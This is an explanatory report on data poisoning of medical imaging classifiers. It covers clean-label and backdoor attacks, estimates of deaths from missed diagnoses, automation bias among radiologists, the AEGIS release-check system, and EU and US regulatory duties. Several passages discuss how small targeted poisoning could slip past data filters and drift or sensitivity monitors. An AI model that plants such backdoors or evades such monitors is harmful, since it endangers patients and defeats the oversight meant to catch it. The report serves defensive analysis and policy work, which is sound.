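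Some methods discard far more than 1%. Han and colleagues used a filter called EPIC for comparison, and against a gradient-matching attack it removed around 40% of CIFAR-10 but found fewer than 100 of the 500 poisoned images.

Setting flagged scans aside for review would be safer than deleting them automatically. At two minutes each, 900 scans would take a radiologist 30 hours, which is reasonable for a product that will read scans from thousands of patients. The developer should also count how many scans of each disease the filter flagged, and compare the model's sensitivity to rare diseases before and after cleaning.

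A clean-label poison has a correct label by design, so a radiologist's agreement with the label isn't enough to clear a scan. Comparing the scan with the hospital's original is more informative. A real scan of a rare disease should match its original exactly, apart from any documented processing, and should belong to a patient whose records mention the disease. A scan that someone altered after it reached the archive won't match, and a fake may have no original.

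## When a wrong reading is a critical mortality risk

A poisoned classifier that overlooks an old, healed rib fracture probably does the patient no harm, but if it overlooks bleeding in the brain, the patient could die within hours. Both errors add the same amount to an attack success rate, so a hospital can't judge from that rate how dangerous an attack would be.

### Severity, probability and detectability

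Severity is how bad the harm is if an error reaches the patient. Probability is how likely an error is to reach the patient, and detectability is how likely someone is to notice the error in time to prevent the harm.

Device manufacturers commonly follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. ISO (2026) repeats this definition in the final draft of its guidance on devices that use machine learning, and published the finished guidance in June 2026. The guidance excludes large language models and generative AI but covers ordinary radiology classifiers.

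Detectability is not part of that definition. A radiologist who catches a wrong reading makes harm less likely, so the catch counts under probability. An annex to ISO 14971 divides probability into two parts:

probability of harm = *P*₁ × *P*₂

*P*₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and *P*₂ is the probability that this situation leads to harm. For a missed brain hemorrhage, *P*₁ could be the chance that a patient with a bleed goes home untreated, and *P*₂ the chance that the patient dies as a result.

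The standard requires a manufacturer's top management to define a policy for acceptable risk, rather than setting one level for everyone. Two companies could therefore agree on every number and still disagree on whether a risk is acceptable.

Engineers using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) score severity, occurrence and detectability separately, usually from 1 to 10, and often multiply the scores. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (2025) gives inaccurate image processing about 10 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 8 for detectability (higher means harder to detect). The product is 400 out of a possible 1,000. Corrupted image files score about 8, 7 and 5, for a product of 280.

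Multiplying the scores can produce odd rankings. For example, an assessor might give poisoning the maximum of 10 for severity and difficulty of detection, but only 2 for occurrence, because nobody has confirmed a case in clinical radiology. The product is 200, which ranks poisoning below corrupted files, even though poisoned readings are usually harder to notice.

Detectability can mean how easily a radiologist catches a wrong reading or how easily someone discovers that the model is poisoned. A radiologist may catch one wrong reading without suspecting the model, which protects that patient but leaves later patients exposed. Discovering the poisoning protects those later patients, but may take much longer.

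### What people mean by "critical"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance in 2016 on the cybersecurity of medical devices already on the market. As one acceptable way to rate harm, it offers a scale adapted from an earlier edition of ISO 14971:

| Level | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that needs no professional treatment |
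| Serious | Injury or impairment that needs professional treatment |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

The phrase "critical mortality risk" is confusing because, on this scale, a missed hemorrhage is catastrophic if it kills the patient and critical if it leaves the patient paralyzed.

Regulators from several countries use the word differently in a framework for medical software. IMDRF (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, sorts software that is a medical device in its own right into four categories, with IV having the highest impact:

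| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Here "critical" describes a patient's situation, before the software has done anything, in which accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. The category is based partly on time pressure, since a doctor may have little chance to reflect on the software's answer in a critical situation but normally has time to spot a mistake in a serious one.

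One of the forum's examples of category IV is software that analyzes brain images from stroke patients to decide on treatment. Doctors treat a stroke caused by a clot very differently from one caused by bleeding, and they have to choose quickly. A similar program that only moved suspicious scans up the reading list would fall into category III, because triage counts as driving clinical management. A pneumonia detector that helps a radiologist diagnose otherwise healthy adults might be only category II.

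These categories depend on what the manufacturer intends the software to do, so a poisoned copy of a product belongs in the same category as an unpoisoned one. The category reflects how much depends on a correct answer, not how often the answer is wrong. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the categories and treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. This distinction makes sense for poisoning too, because the same corrupted network could be a nuisance in one hospital and lethal in another.

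In *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security*, Wang, Zhang and Yagemann (2025) classify emergency medicine, pharmacology and toxicology, and psychiatry as "critical-risk" specialties because errors there can be immediately life-threatening. They place oncology, pediatrics and cardiology one level lower, and dermatology in the lowest group. Their proposed framework covers attacks that trick language models into giving dangerous advice or leaking patient records. It doesn't cover poisoning, and they leave radiology for future work.

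Wang and colleagues' ranking also conflicts with the regulators'. IMDRF classifies software that judges whether a skin lesion is malignant as category IV, because the disease may be life-threatening. Wang and colleagues ranked specialties partly by how fast an error can kill, and a missed melanoma is usually slow to kill.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) uses yet another scale in a healthcare case study. It rates the impact of misdiagnosing a critical illness as 5, "catastrophic", and scores likelihood separately. That system is also a language model, so the score doesn't transfer to an image classifier, but the reasoning about irreversible harm would apply to a missed hemorrhage.

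### Has anyone rated radiology poisoning critical?

There appears to be no published assessment that rates the poisoning of a radiology classifier "critical" because of the deaths it would cause. The nearest thing is a table in which Abtahi and colleagues rank their eight hypothetical scenarios by how urgently hospitals should defend against them. They give the poisoned pneumonia detector a priority of "high". Four other scenarios get "critical":

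- organ transplant allocation
- the allocation of intensive care beds and ventilators in a crisis
- pretrained models from a compromised vendor
- federated learning on pathology slides

Abtahi and colleagues explain that the transplant, crisis and vendor scenarios are critical because they involve life-or-death decisions. They leave federated learning out of this explanation, although it is also rated critical in the table. The explanation also doesn't separate the critical scenarios from the others very well, since a missed pneumonia can kill.

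The vendor scenario comes closest to a critical rating for radiology because its models include some for medical imaging, such as variants of MedCLIP. Abtahi and colleagues call this the most dangerous class of scenario. They argue that one attack could reach hundreds of hospitals and millions of patients, that the backdoor would be hard to remove, and that no single hospital would see the whole pattern. They also worry that a hostile state could plant a backdoor in advance and use it in a geopolitical crisis. These are reasons to expect many victims or a late discovery, but they would apply equally to a model that detects a harmless condition.

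In *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026) describe a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a radiotherapy company, that affected cancer treatment at over 170 facilities. The attack shows how many hospitals can depend on one supplier, although it didn't involve poisoning. Chase and colleagues also warn that tainted training data could lead to misdiagnosis or improper treatment, and that the corrupted algorithm would be present in every deployed system. Radiology has the most products at stake, with 1,039 of the 1,357 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list at the end of September 2025.

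Abtahi and colleagues don't estimate deaths for the pneumonia scenario. In their preprint, they say they modeled missed life-threatening diseases using published survival statistics and assumed that later safeguards would prevent some of the harm. This approach is sensible, but readers can't check the result without the inputs.

| Source | What the source rates | What "critical" means |
|---|---|---|
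| FDA, adapting ISO 14971 | Harm to a patient | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury, one level below death |
| IMDRF | The patient's situation | Accurate or timely care is vital to avoid death or lasting harm |
| Wang and colleagues | Medical specialties | Errors can be immediately life-threatening |
| Abtahi and colleagues | Urgency of defending against a scenario | Hospitals should act immediately |

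### Who would catch the mistake

For a poisoned model to cause a death, it must miss a disease that is deadly if untreated, and the people treating the patient must fail to catch the miss, so that treatment comes late or never. The delay must also determine whether the patient survives, which it often doesn't.

There is fairly good evidence that a poisoned model can miss a deadly disease, at least when the attack uses false labels. Coduri's white square made one network miss brain tumors 98.9% of the time, and Kulkarni and colleagues made a pneumonia detector perform worse on chosen age and sex groups without any trigger. The consequences of a miss depend on how the hospital uses the model.

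In many hospitals a radiologist reads every scan and also sees the model's answer. The danger here is automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine even against the evidence in front of you. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for it by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that was supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

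| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

This study resembles poisoning more closely than most studies of automation bias do, because someone chose the errors and the readers had first come to trust the system. Readers would trust a poisoned model even more, since it would be right about nearly all patients outside the targeted group. But the study counted a neighboring BI-RADS category as wrong even if the patient would still have had a biopsy, so radiologists would probably miss a smaller share of cancers than these figures suggest.

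The visibility of the disease also matters. Ordinary models tend to miss faint or unusual findings that radiologists also find hard. A poisoned model might miss a large, obvious pneumonia, but a radiologist who looked at the scan for even a few seconds would probably catch the error. An early lung cancer is often a small spot, so a radiologist could much more readily accept the model's failure to flag it.

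Other hospitals use AI for triage. The radiologist still reads every scan, but the model's output sets the order, so the main harm from a miss is delay. Mohammad Arbabshirani and colleagues (2018) ran a hemorrhage detector on routine head CTs for three months. It moved 94 of 347 scans to the front of the queue, and 60 of those showed a hemorrhage. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for the scans it moved up, compared with 512 minutes for other routine scans. A poisoned detector that missed a hemorrhage would have left the patient in the routine queue, typically for more than eight hours. A patient who arrives unconscious by ambulance wouldn't wait that long, even if the model missed the hemorrhage, because the scan wouldn't be routine.

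In autonomous reading, a model clears some scans as normal and no radiologist looks at them. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated how this might work for chest X-rays, using 1,529 patients in Denmark. A commercial tool cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. Hospitals might reasonably accept that error rate from an unpoisoned model. But if somebody had poisoned the tool, the only remaining safeguard would be a doctor who noticed that the patient was too ill for a normal result. ISO's draft guidance likewise calls human oversight critical for devices that can act with little or no user involvement.

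### What a missed diagnosis costs

The relevant measure of harm from a missed reading is added mortality, the increase in a patient's risk of death caused by the miss. The disease's death rate overstates this harm because some patients die even with perfect care.

Pulmonary embolism has the most direct evidence of how often patients die without treatment, from a trial that no ethics committee would allow today. In 1960, Barritt and Jordan reported that 5 of 19 untreated patients died of an embolism, while none of the 16 patients given blood thinners did. That is a difference of about 26 percentage points, but with so few patients, the true death rate without treatment could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 51%. Barritt and Jordan diagnosed the patients from symptoms and simple tests. CT finds many smaller clots that they would have missed, and those are probably less dangerous to leave untreated.

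The US National Lung Screening Trial, which published its main results in 2011, allows a rough estimate for early lung cancer. It assigned about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers to annual screening by either CT or chest X-ray. Lung cancer killed 356 people in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group, a difference of 87. CT screening found 649 cancers, so it prevented roughly one death for every seven or eight cancers it found. This suggests that missing an early lung cancer raises the patient's risk of dying from it by about 13 percentage points. The estimate could be somewhat low, because X-ray screening found some cancers too.

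Annual screening normally gives a radiologist another chance to find a cancer missed the year before. A poisoned model might remove that chance. If it has learned to ignore nodules in women over 70, it will probably miss a woman's nodule again the next year, when the cancer may have spread.

The figures for brain hemorrhage are harder to interpret because about 40% of patients die within a month, and many of them would die however quickly a doctor read the scan. INTERACT3 (2023), a large international trial, found that promptly treating blood pressure, blood sugar, fever and abnormal clotting reduced the odds of a poor outcome by 14%, a modest benefit. A missed hemorrhage could do much more harm to particular patients, such as those taking blood thinners whose effects doctors could have reversed. In the worst case, a doctor would probably mistake the hemorrhage for a stroke caused by a clot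 and give the patient a clot-dissolving drug.

Pneumonia, the disease in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, may be a poor choice for an attacker who wants to kill people. Peter Houck and colleagues (2004) studied more than 13,000 older Americans hospitalized with pneumonia who had not yet taken antibiotics. Of those who got antibiotics within four hours of arrival, 11.6% died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those who got them later. The study was observational, so the delay may not explain all of the difference. Never treating severe pneumonia would be far worse than treating it a few hours late, but doctors often start antibiotics because of fever, cough and low oxygen, without relying on the X-ray alone.

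### Counting the deaths

The chain from a poisoned model to a death can be written as a product:

deaths = *N* × *q* × *t* × *m* × (1 − *c*) × *d*

Here *N* is the number of scans, and *q* is the share that show the disease. The attack targets a share *t* of the patients whose scans show it, the model misses a share *m* of those targeted, and readers catch a share *c* of the misses. Finally, *d* is the added mortality for a patient whose disease nobody catches.

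Suppose a hospital group runs a poisoned model on 100,000 scans, and 1% of them, from 1,000 patients, show the disease. The attack targets 10% of those patients, or 100 people, and the model misses the disease in 80 of them. Radiologists catch 75% of the misses, which leaves 20 patients undiagnosed. If a missed diagnosis raises the risk of death by 20 percentage points, four of those 20 patients die as a result.

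These inputs are illustrative. If an unpoisoned model would have missed 10% of the targeted patients, the same calculation gives 0.5 deaths without an attack, so the attack causes 3.5 additional deaths.

The next table uses the estimates above for added mortality and keeps the model's 80 misses. The 46% column uses the figure for very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, which is a stretch because they were reading mammograms. The last column represents fully autonomous reading.

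| Disease | Added mortality | Deaths if readers catch 75% | Deaths if readers catch 46% | Deaths if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 26 points | 5.2 | 11.2 | 20.8 |
| Early lung cancer | 13 points | 2.6 | 5.6 | 10.4 |
| Pneumonia, treated late | 1.1 points | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The pneumonia attack causes fewer deaths when nobody checks the model's readings than the embolism attack does when careful readers check them. The pneumonia figure is based on the assumption that someone eventually treats the patient, which may be too optimistic if a model wrongly clears the scan and the patient goes home.

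The formula is a product, so doubling *N*, *q*, *t*, *m* or *d* doubles the number of deaths, but some inputs could realistically change more than others. This table varies one input at a time from the original example with four deaths. The ranges are guesses, except for the top value for added mortality.

| Input | Original value | Favorable value | Deaths | Unfavorable value | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
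| Scans that show the disease | 1% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 5% | 20 |
| Diseased patients targeted | 10% | 2% | 0.8 | 50% | 20 |
| Targeted patients the model misses | 80% | 20% | 1 | 100% | 5 |
| Misses that readers catch | 75% | 95% | 0.8 | 0% | 16 |
| Added mortality | 20 points | 1 point | 0.2 | 26 points | 5.2 |

The attacker's choice of disease affects the result most, because it determines both how many scans show the disease and how much a miss adds to mortality. Changing both inputs together moves the result from 0.02 deaths to 26. A hospital can't control that choice, but it can decide how carefully people check the model's answers. Compared with no human check, one that catches 95% of misses cuts deaths from 16 to 0.8.

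Further increases in the model's miss rate matter least when the rate is already high. Improving an attack from 80% to 100% adds only one death. This is something of a problem for the poisoning literature, which usually presents attack success rate as the main result and almost never measures what a radiologist does next.

The attacker's need to stay unnoticed limits the size of the targeted group. An attack on half of all patients with the disease would cause 20 deaths in this example, but a basic test on clean scans should reveal it. With a backdoor, *t* is the share of diseased patients whose scans carry the trigger. This share could be close to zero if somebody has to add the trigger by hand.

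### False alarms and harmless misses

If *d* is zero, the attack causes no deaths, however successful it is. An attack that makes a model miss healed fractures or mild spinal arthritis may embarrass the vendor, but it is not a critical mortality risk.

In the attack by Nwadike and colleagues, the trigger caused false positives, making a model report a disease that the patient didn't have. A false positive usually leads to a second look, another scan or, at worst, a needless biopsy. IMDRF lists avoiding unnecessary interventions such as biopsies among the reasons accuracy matters in a "serious" situation, one step below "critical".

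A false alarm can still do lasting harm. If a model reports bleeding in a patient whose stroke came from a clot, and the doctor believes it, the patient may not get the drug that could have prevented paralysis. On the FDA's scale, the paralysis would be critical harm, even though the patient survives.

False alarms can also affect many more people because most scans are normal. Of the 100,000 scans in the example, 99,000 don't show the disease. If an attack targeted 10% of these and made the model flag 80% of that group, the group would have 7,920 false alarms. If readers dismissed 75% of them, they would still send 1,980 people for further tests. If the tests killed one person in 1,000, about two people would die, half as many as in the original example.

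But this attack would be hard to hide. Over 100,000 scans, an unpoisoned model with a specificity of 95% would produce about 4,950 false alarms, and the poisoned one would produce about 12,400. Radiologists would start complaining well before the hospital reached that many scans. Missed diseases don't create this extra work, so they are harder to notice, which is another reason to worry about them more than false alarms.

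### Why a small number can still be critical

A hospital manager might wonder why four deaths in 100,000 scans (0.004%) counts as a critical risk, especially if the same model also saves lives by finding diseases that radiologists miss.

A severity level describes what happens to a patient harmed by the error, so death is the top level of the FDA's scale whether four people die or 4,000. Averaging the risk across all scans also hides who bears it. All four deaths occur among the 100 targeted patients with the disease, who each face a 4% risk, a thousand times the average.

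The estimate of four deaths also applies only if the attack has already happened. If the chance of an attack were one in 1,000 per year and the hospital did 100,000 scans a year, the expected number of deaths would be 0.004 a year. Nobody has the data to estimate that chance. The FDA notes that, when data are missing, conventional approaches to device risk use a "reasonable worst-case estimate" or set the probability to one. With a probability of one, the rating depends on severity alone, so almost any tool that looks for a deadly disease will get a high rating.

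The FDA accepts this approach but suggests scoring how easy a weakness is to exploit, for example with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. An assessor would consider what access the attacker needs and whether anyone has shown that the attack works. That would distinguish between attacks that the worst-case method treats alike. Researchers have demonstrated backdoors that use false labels on X-rays and MRI many times, but no one has demonstrated on medical images the version of the pneumonia attack in which the added scans carry correct labels and no trigger. The manufacturer then combines exploitability with severity to decide whether the risk is "controlled" or "uncontrolled".

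There is a good argument for giving the worst case more weight when attacks are deliberate. Accidental errors occur more or less regardless of how much harm they do, so an average is informative. An attacker can choose the disease, the patients and perhaps a hospital where nobody checks the model's answers, so past error rates are a weak guide to what an attacker would do.

The argument against rating every tool that looks for a deadly condition as critical is that a rating is useless if everything gets it. A hospital with 30 AI tools, 25 of which look for such a condition, would learn little from 25 critical ratings. Even a crude estimate of deaths for each tool would be more useful, along with the share of misses that human readers are assumed to catch.

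By that standard, Abtahi and colleagues' "high" rating for the pneumonia detector seems about right while radiologists still read the X-rays. A tool that clears chest CTs for pulmonary embolism with no human check would deserve "critical" even in one hospital group, with about 21 deaths per 100,000 scans under the assumptions above. Numbers also make the rating for the vendor scenario easier to defend. If 200 hospitals each ran the poisoned pneumonia model on 100,000 scans, 0.22 deaths at each would total 44, and few of those hospitals would have reason to suspect a problem.

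## What regulators require of training data and testing

Neither the EU nor the US requires the maker of a radiology classifier to run a specific poisoning test before selling it. EU law will require makers to take measures against data poisoning, starting August 2, 2028 for most AI medical devices. US law already has a general requirement that makers manage cybersecurity, but that requirement doesn't mention training data.

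### Article 15 and the EU's device rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to withstand attackers who try to change how they behave. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data, which the article calls data poisoning. It lists tampering with pretrained components separately, so a vendor that fine-tunes a pretrained network has to consider both. The words "where appropriate" leave room to argue about which measures a product needs.

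Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires makers to track where their training data came from and how they labeled and cleaned it, and to keep the data as free of errors as possible. A clean-label poisoned scan could pass a check for errors because its label is correct, so the requirement to track each scan's origin is probably more useful against this attack.

Diagnostic software must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which requires makers to follow the state of the art in information security and protect against unauthorized access, but doesn't mention data poisoning. An AI device counts as high-risk under the AI Act if the MDR requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. That body will check compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act as part of the device assessment.

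*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's own list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, it postponed them to August 2, 2028. The later date applies to medical devices because the MDR is one of those sets of rules, as the law firm Freshfields also notes. A tool that moves suspected brain hemorrhages up the reading queue may be an exception. It might fall into both groups, because the list of sensitive uses includes triage of emergency patients, and the recital explaining the dates doesn't address such products.

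Even after August 2028, many classifiers could be exempt from the new duties. If a vendor sells the first copy of a pneumonia detector in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. The recital on this grace period leaves unclear whether retraining on new scans counts as a significant design change.

Article 15 might also never apply to medical devices in its present form. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those areas. Device makers have an incentive to claim that the MDR's general wording on security is equivalent to a duty that names data poisoning, but that claim would be hard to defend. The industry association MedTech Europe sees the revision of the MDR as its next chance to remove the overlap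 between the two laws.

A December 2025 proposal, which is not yet law, would go further and stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices, though the Commission could write new rules for them later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission for rules adapted to AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

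### Cybersecurity duties in the US

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. That should include most radiology classifiers. A company seeking FDA authorization for a cyber device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, provide patches, and list the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.

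These duties don't fit poisoning well. A list of software components might name a third-party network, but it needn't say which scans trained it. Patching a poisoned model would usually mean retraining it and testing the result, which takes much longer than correcting and testing a few lines of code. Still, a company that retrains its product on hospital scans would have trouble arguing that the security of that process is irrelevant.

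FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance, which the agency revised in June 2025 to cover section 524B, explains what to submit. It recommends threat modeling and several kinds of security testing, including penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. A penetration test could show that an outsider can write to the training archive, but it wouldn't show how 300 altered scans would affect the model.

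FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, deals with AI more directly and includes data poisoning among the threats makers should consider. In July 2026 it was still marked "Not for implementation". The final version would only be a recommendation, and FDA had put it on the B-list of its planned guidance, which is for documents it intends to publish if resources allow.

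### Is adversarial testing mandatory?

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking a model to see how it fails. Abtahi and colleagues write in one place that regulators "rarely" mandate it, and in another that current frameworks don't require it. They are right that no EU or US rule described here prescribes a poisoning test for a radiology classifier. But they don't mention Article 15 or section 524B, and for the AI Act they cite a European Parliament page from 2023, the year before the EU adopted the final text.

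A maker could meet its duty under Article 15 to address poisoning with access controls, provenance records and checks on patient groups, without testing a deliberately poisoned copy of its model. An assessor could ask why the maker thinks those measures are enough, and such a test might be the best answer, but the article doesn't say which attack to simulate, how many images to poison or what result counts as a pass.

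Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing for the most powerful general-purpose AI models, those that pose "systemic risk". So the legislators could have used the same wording for high-risk systems, but they chose a more flexible duty.

| Rule | Legal force | Relevance to poisoning | Specified poisoning test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding; for most AI devices from August 2, 2028 | Requires measures against it where appropriate | No |
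| MDR | Binding now | General information security | No |
| Section 524B | Binding now | General cybersecurity and patches | No |
| FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance | Recommendation | Threat modeling and security testing | No |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled software | Draft as of July 2026 | Lists poisoning as a threat | No |

There is a reasonable case for leaving the test unspecified, because a fixed test with a white square in the corner would be easy to pass and would show little about an attack with correct labels. But without a fixed test, two vendors can both claim to have addressed poisoning after doing very different amounts of work. Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require poisoning tests before a product goes on sale and to set up a way of reporting suspected attacks. The reporting proposal seems easier to adopt now because it doesn't require agreement on a standard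 test.

### Retraining under a change control plan

Makers generally lock an AI device after authorization, so the model stays the same until they release a new version. A predetermined change control plan lets a maker agree on certain updates with FDA in advance. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the maker then doesn't need a new submission for each of those updates.

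FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans and replaced a final version from December 2024. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give a model blanket permission to keep learning on its own.

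The FDA reviews the plan but not every later batch of scans, so someone who poisons an unreviewed batch has to get past only the maker's checks. A plan could make this harder by requiring provenance records and separate results for each patient group, but setting only a minimum overall accuracy would do little to prevent it.

The AI Act has a related provision, Article 43(4), which lets a maker document changes in advance and avoid a new assessment when it makes them. But according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026), the EU has no full equivalent of FDA's plans, and it remains unclear which changes are large enough to need reassessment.

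AEGIS is a proposed system for deciding whether a retrained model is fit for release. Its developers include Abtahi and Seoane, who also wrote the poisoning paper. After each retraining, AEGIS tests the new model on a fixed set of patients whose data is never used for training. It then approves the model, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. It also issues a separate alert if the version already in use seems to be at risk.

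In a preprint, Afdideh and colleagues tested AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using a fixed test set of 4,067 patients. In the last of 11 rounds, they added 25,000 corrupted records, about half of the training data. They had flipped 80% of the positive labels and 30% of the negative ones, and added heavy noise. Sensitivity fell to 42.8%, below the 65% minimum, and AEGIS rejected the model and raised an alarm.

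That corruption was crude, and a small targeted attack could pass. AEGIS sends a sepsis model for review if its sensitivity drops more than 1.5 percentage points below that of the first approved version. In the earlier example of an attack on a group with 2% of the pneumonia cases, overall sensitivity fell by 1.4 points, so a pneumonia detector with the same tolerance would have passed.

The published results also seem inconsistent with this rule. In round 7, sensitivity was 70.2%, 2.1 points below the reference of 72.3%, and AEGIS sent the model for review. In round 8, sensitivity was 69.7%, 2.6 points below the reference, yet AEGIS approved the model. Unusual incoming data triggered the alarm in round 8, but the drop in sensitivity did not.

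AEGIS also checks for drift, a change in the kind of data coming in. In the sepsis test, it compared the distributions of 34 measurements between batches and detected every batch of 500 or more patients from a different hospital, with no false alarms. A few hundred poisoned scans would be much harder to find this way. If 250 of a hospital's 20,000 scans were poisoned, they would shift the cumulative distribution of a measurement by at most about 1.2 percentage points, even if they differed completely from the rest on that measurement. With 34 measurements and a comparison set of the same size, the statistical test can detect only gaps of about 1.9 points or more.

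AEGIS also worked on images. In the preprint, Afdideh and colleagues retrained a network that outlines brain tumors on MRI, first with scans taken after treatment and then with scans from before surgery. As they added more pre-surgery scans, the network improved on those but got worse on the fixed test set of 200 post-treatment patients, where its average Dice score fell from 0.742 to 0.698. AEGIS rejected all five later versions. The same rule could stop a poisoned update if the attack harms patients who are well represented in the fixed set.

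The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that AEGIS doesn't explicitly address attackers. They suggest adding Abtahi and colleagues' proposed comparison with older versions, but they haven't tested it against realistic poisoning.

### Do privacy laws hinder detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that patient privacy laws also protect poisoners, because finding an attack may require comparing many patients' records. Their main scenario does not involve scans. An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms, AI software writes up the visits, and the false records later train other models. To notice the pattern, a hospital would have to look for suspicious similarities between patients.

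For the US, they cite the privacy rule under HIPAA, the main health privacy law (45 CFR 164.501 to 164.512). They say that hospitals can use records for operations or research under conditions such as ethics-board approval, removal of identities and data-use agreements, but that most hospitals avoid large-scale anomaly detection because of the compliance risk. For the EU, they cite Articles 6 (legal grounds for using personal data), 9 (sensitive data such as health records) and 22 (automated decisions) of the GDPR, the general data protection law.

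The paper then concedes that both laws allow the use of data for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and it calls the difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". Hospitals would need formal monitoring procedures and a documented reason for them. This position is more defensible than the paper's description of a "legal paradox".

The argument that hospitals can already monitor lawfully is even stronger for radiology. Ethics-board approval is mainly a condition for research, and HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records for quality assessment and auditing without asking each patient. HIPAA's security rule also requires hospitals to protect electronic patient data from improper alteration, record activity in the systems that hold it, and review those records regularly. These records include the kind of access logs an investigator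 would want after a suspected poisoning.

In the EU, Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate security, including protection of the data's integrity. Explicit consent is only one of several possible grounds for automated pattern analysis with legal or significant effects, though Abtahi and colleagues say that Articles 6, 9 and 22 require it. Article 22 concerns decisions about people, and setting aside a training scan because its pixels look odd does not decide anything about the patient's care.

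The GDPR does create some obstacles. Its "legitimate interests" ground, which Abtahi and colleagues cite, isn't available to public authorities carrying out their official tasks, so many public hospitals would need another legal basis. The health-data exception they cite covers the safety of medical devices, but it depends on a suitable EU or national law, so whether it applies could differ between countries.

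Sharing records between hospitals is harder than monitoring within one. Under HIPAA, a hospital can generally share identifiable records for another hospital's quality checks only if both have treated the patient, so a group of 50 hospitals couldn't simply pool named records to look for a poisoner. They could still compare error rates or de-identified scans, and HIPAA allows a hospital to report a safety problem with an FDA-regulated product to the manufacturer.

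Removing patients' identities can leave a developer unable to match a suspicious scan with the original. HIPAA lets the hospital keep a code that links the two, so the developer can ask the hospital to check without learning who the patient is. The hospital has to plan for this, because the link can't be restored later if it didn't keep the code.

A new Article 4a in the EU's AI Act also makes it easier to test patient groups separately. It allows makers and hospitals to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when other data won't do. This could expose an attack on an ethnic group even if everyone assumes the bias is accidental. But makers and hospitals must not share the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias, which could hamper a later investigation. The EU was still negotiating separate changes to the GDPR when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters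 into force, amending the AI Act* appeared.

### When the hospital trains the model

A hospital that trains a classifier for its own patients takes on much of the responsibility a vendor would have. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets an EU hospital make and use its own device without the usual outside assessment if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The device must still meet the MDR's basic safety requirements, and the hospital must run a quality management system, review experience from clinical use and correct problems. The hospital can't pass the device to another legal entity.

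The AI Act also covers organizations that put their own AI systems into service (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But a device is high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment, and the in-house route doesn't involve one. On a literal reading, Article 15 might therefore never apply to a pneumonia detector that a hospital builds itself, even though the hospital may have fewer security staff than a vendor. The health committee's position of December 2026 would give hospitals more flexibility with in-house devices, but it also calls for rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk ones.

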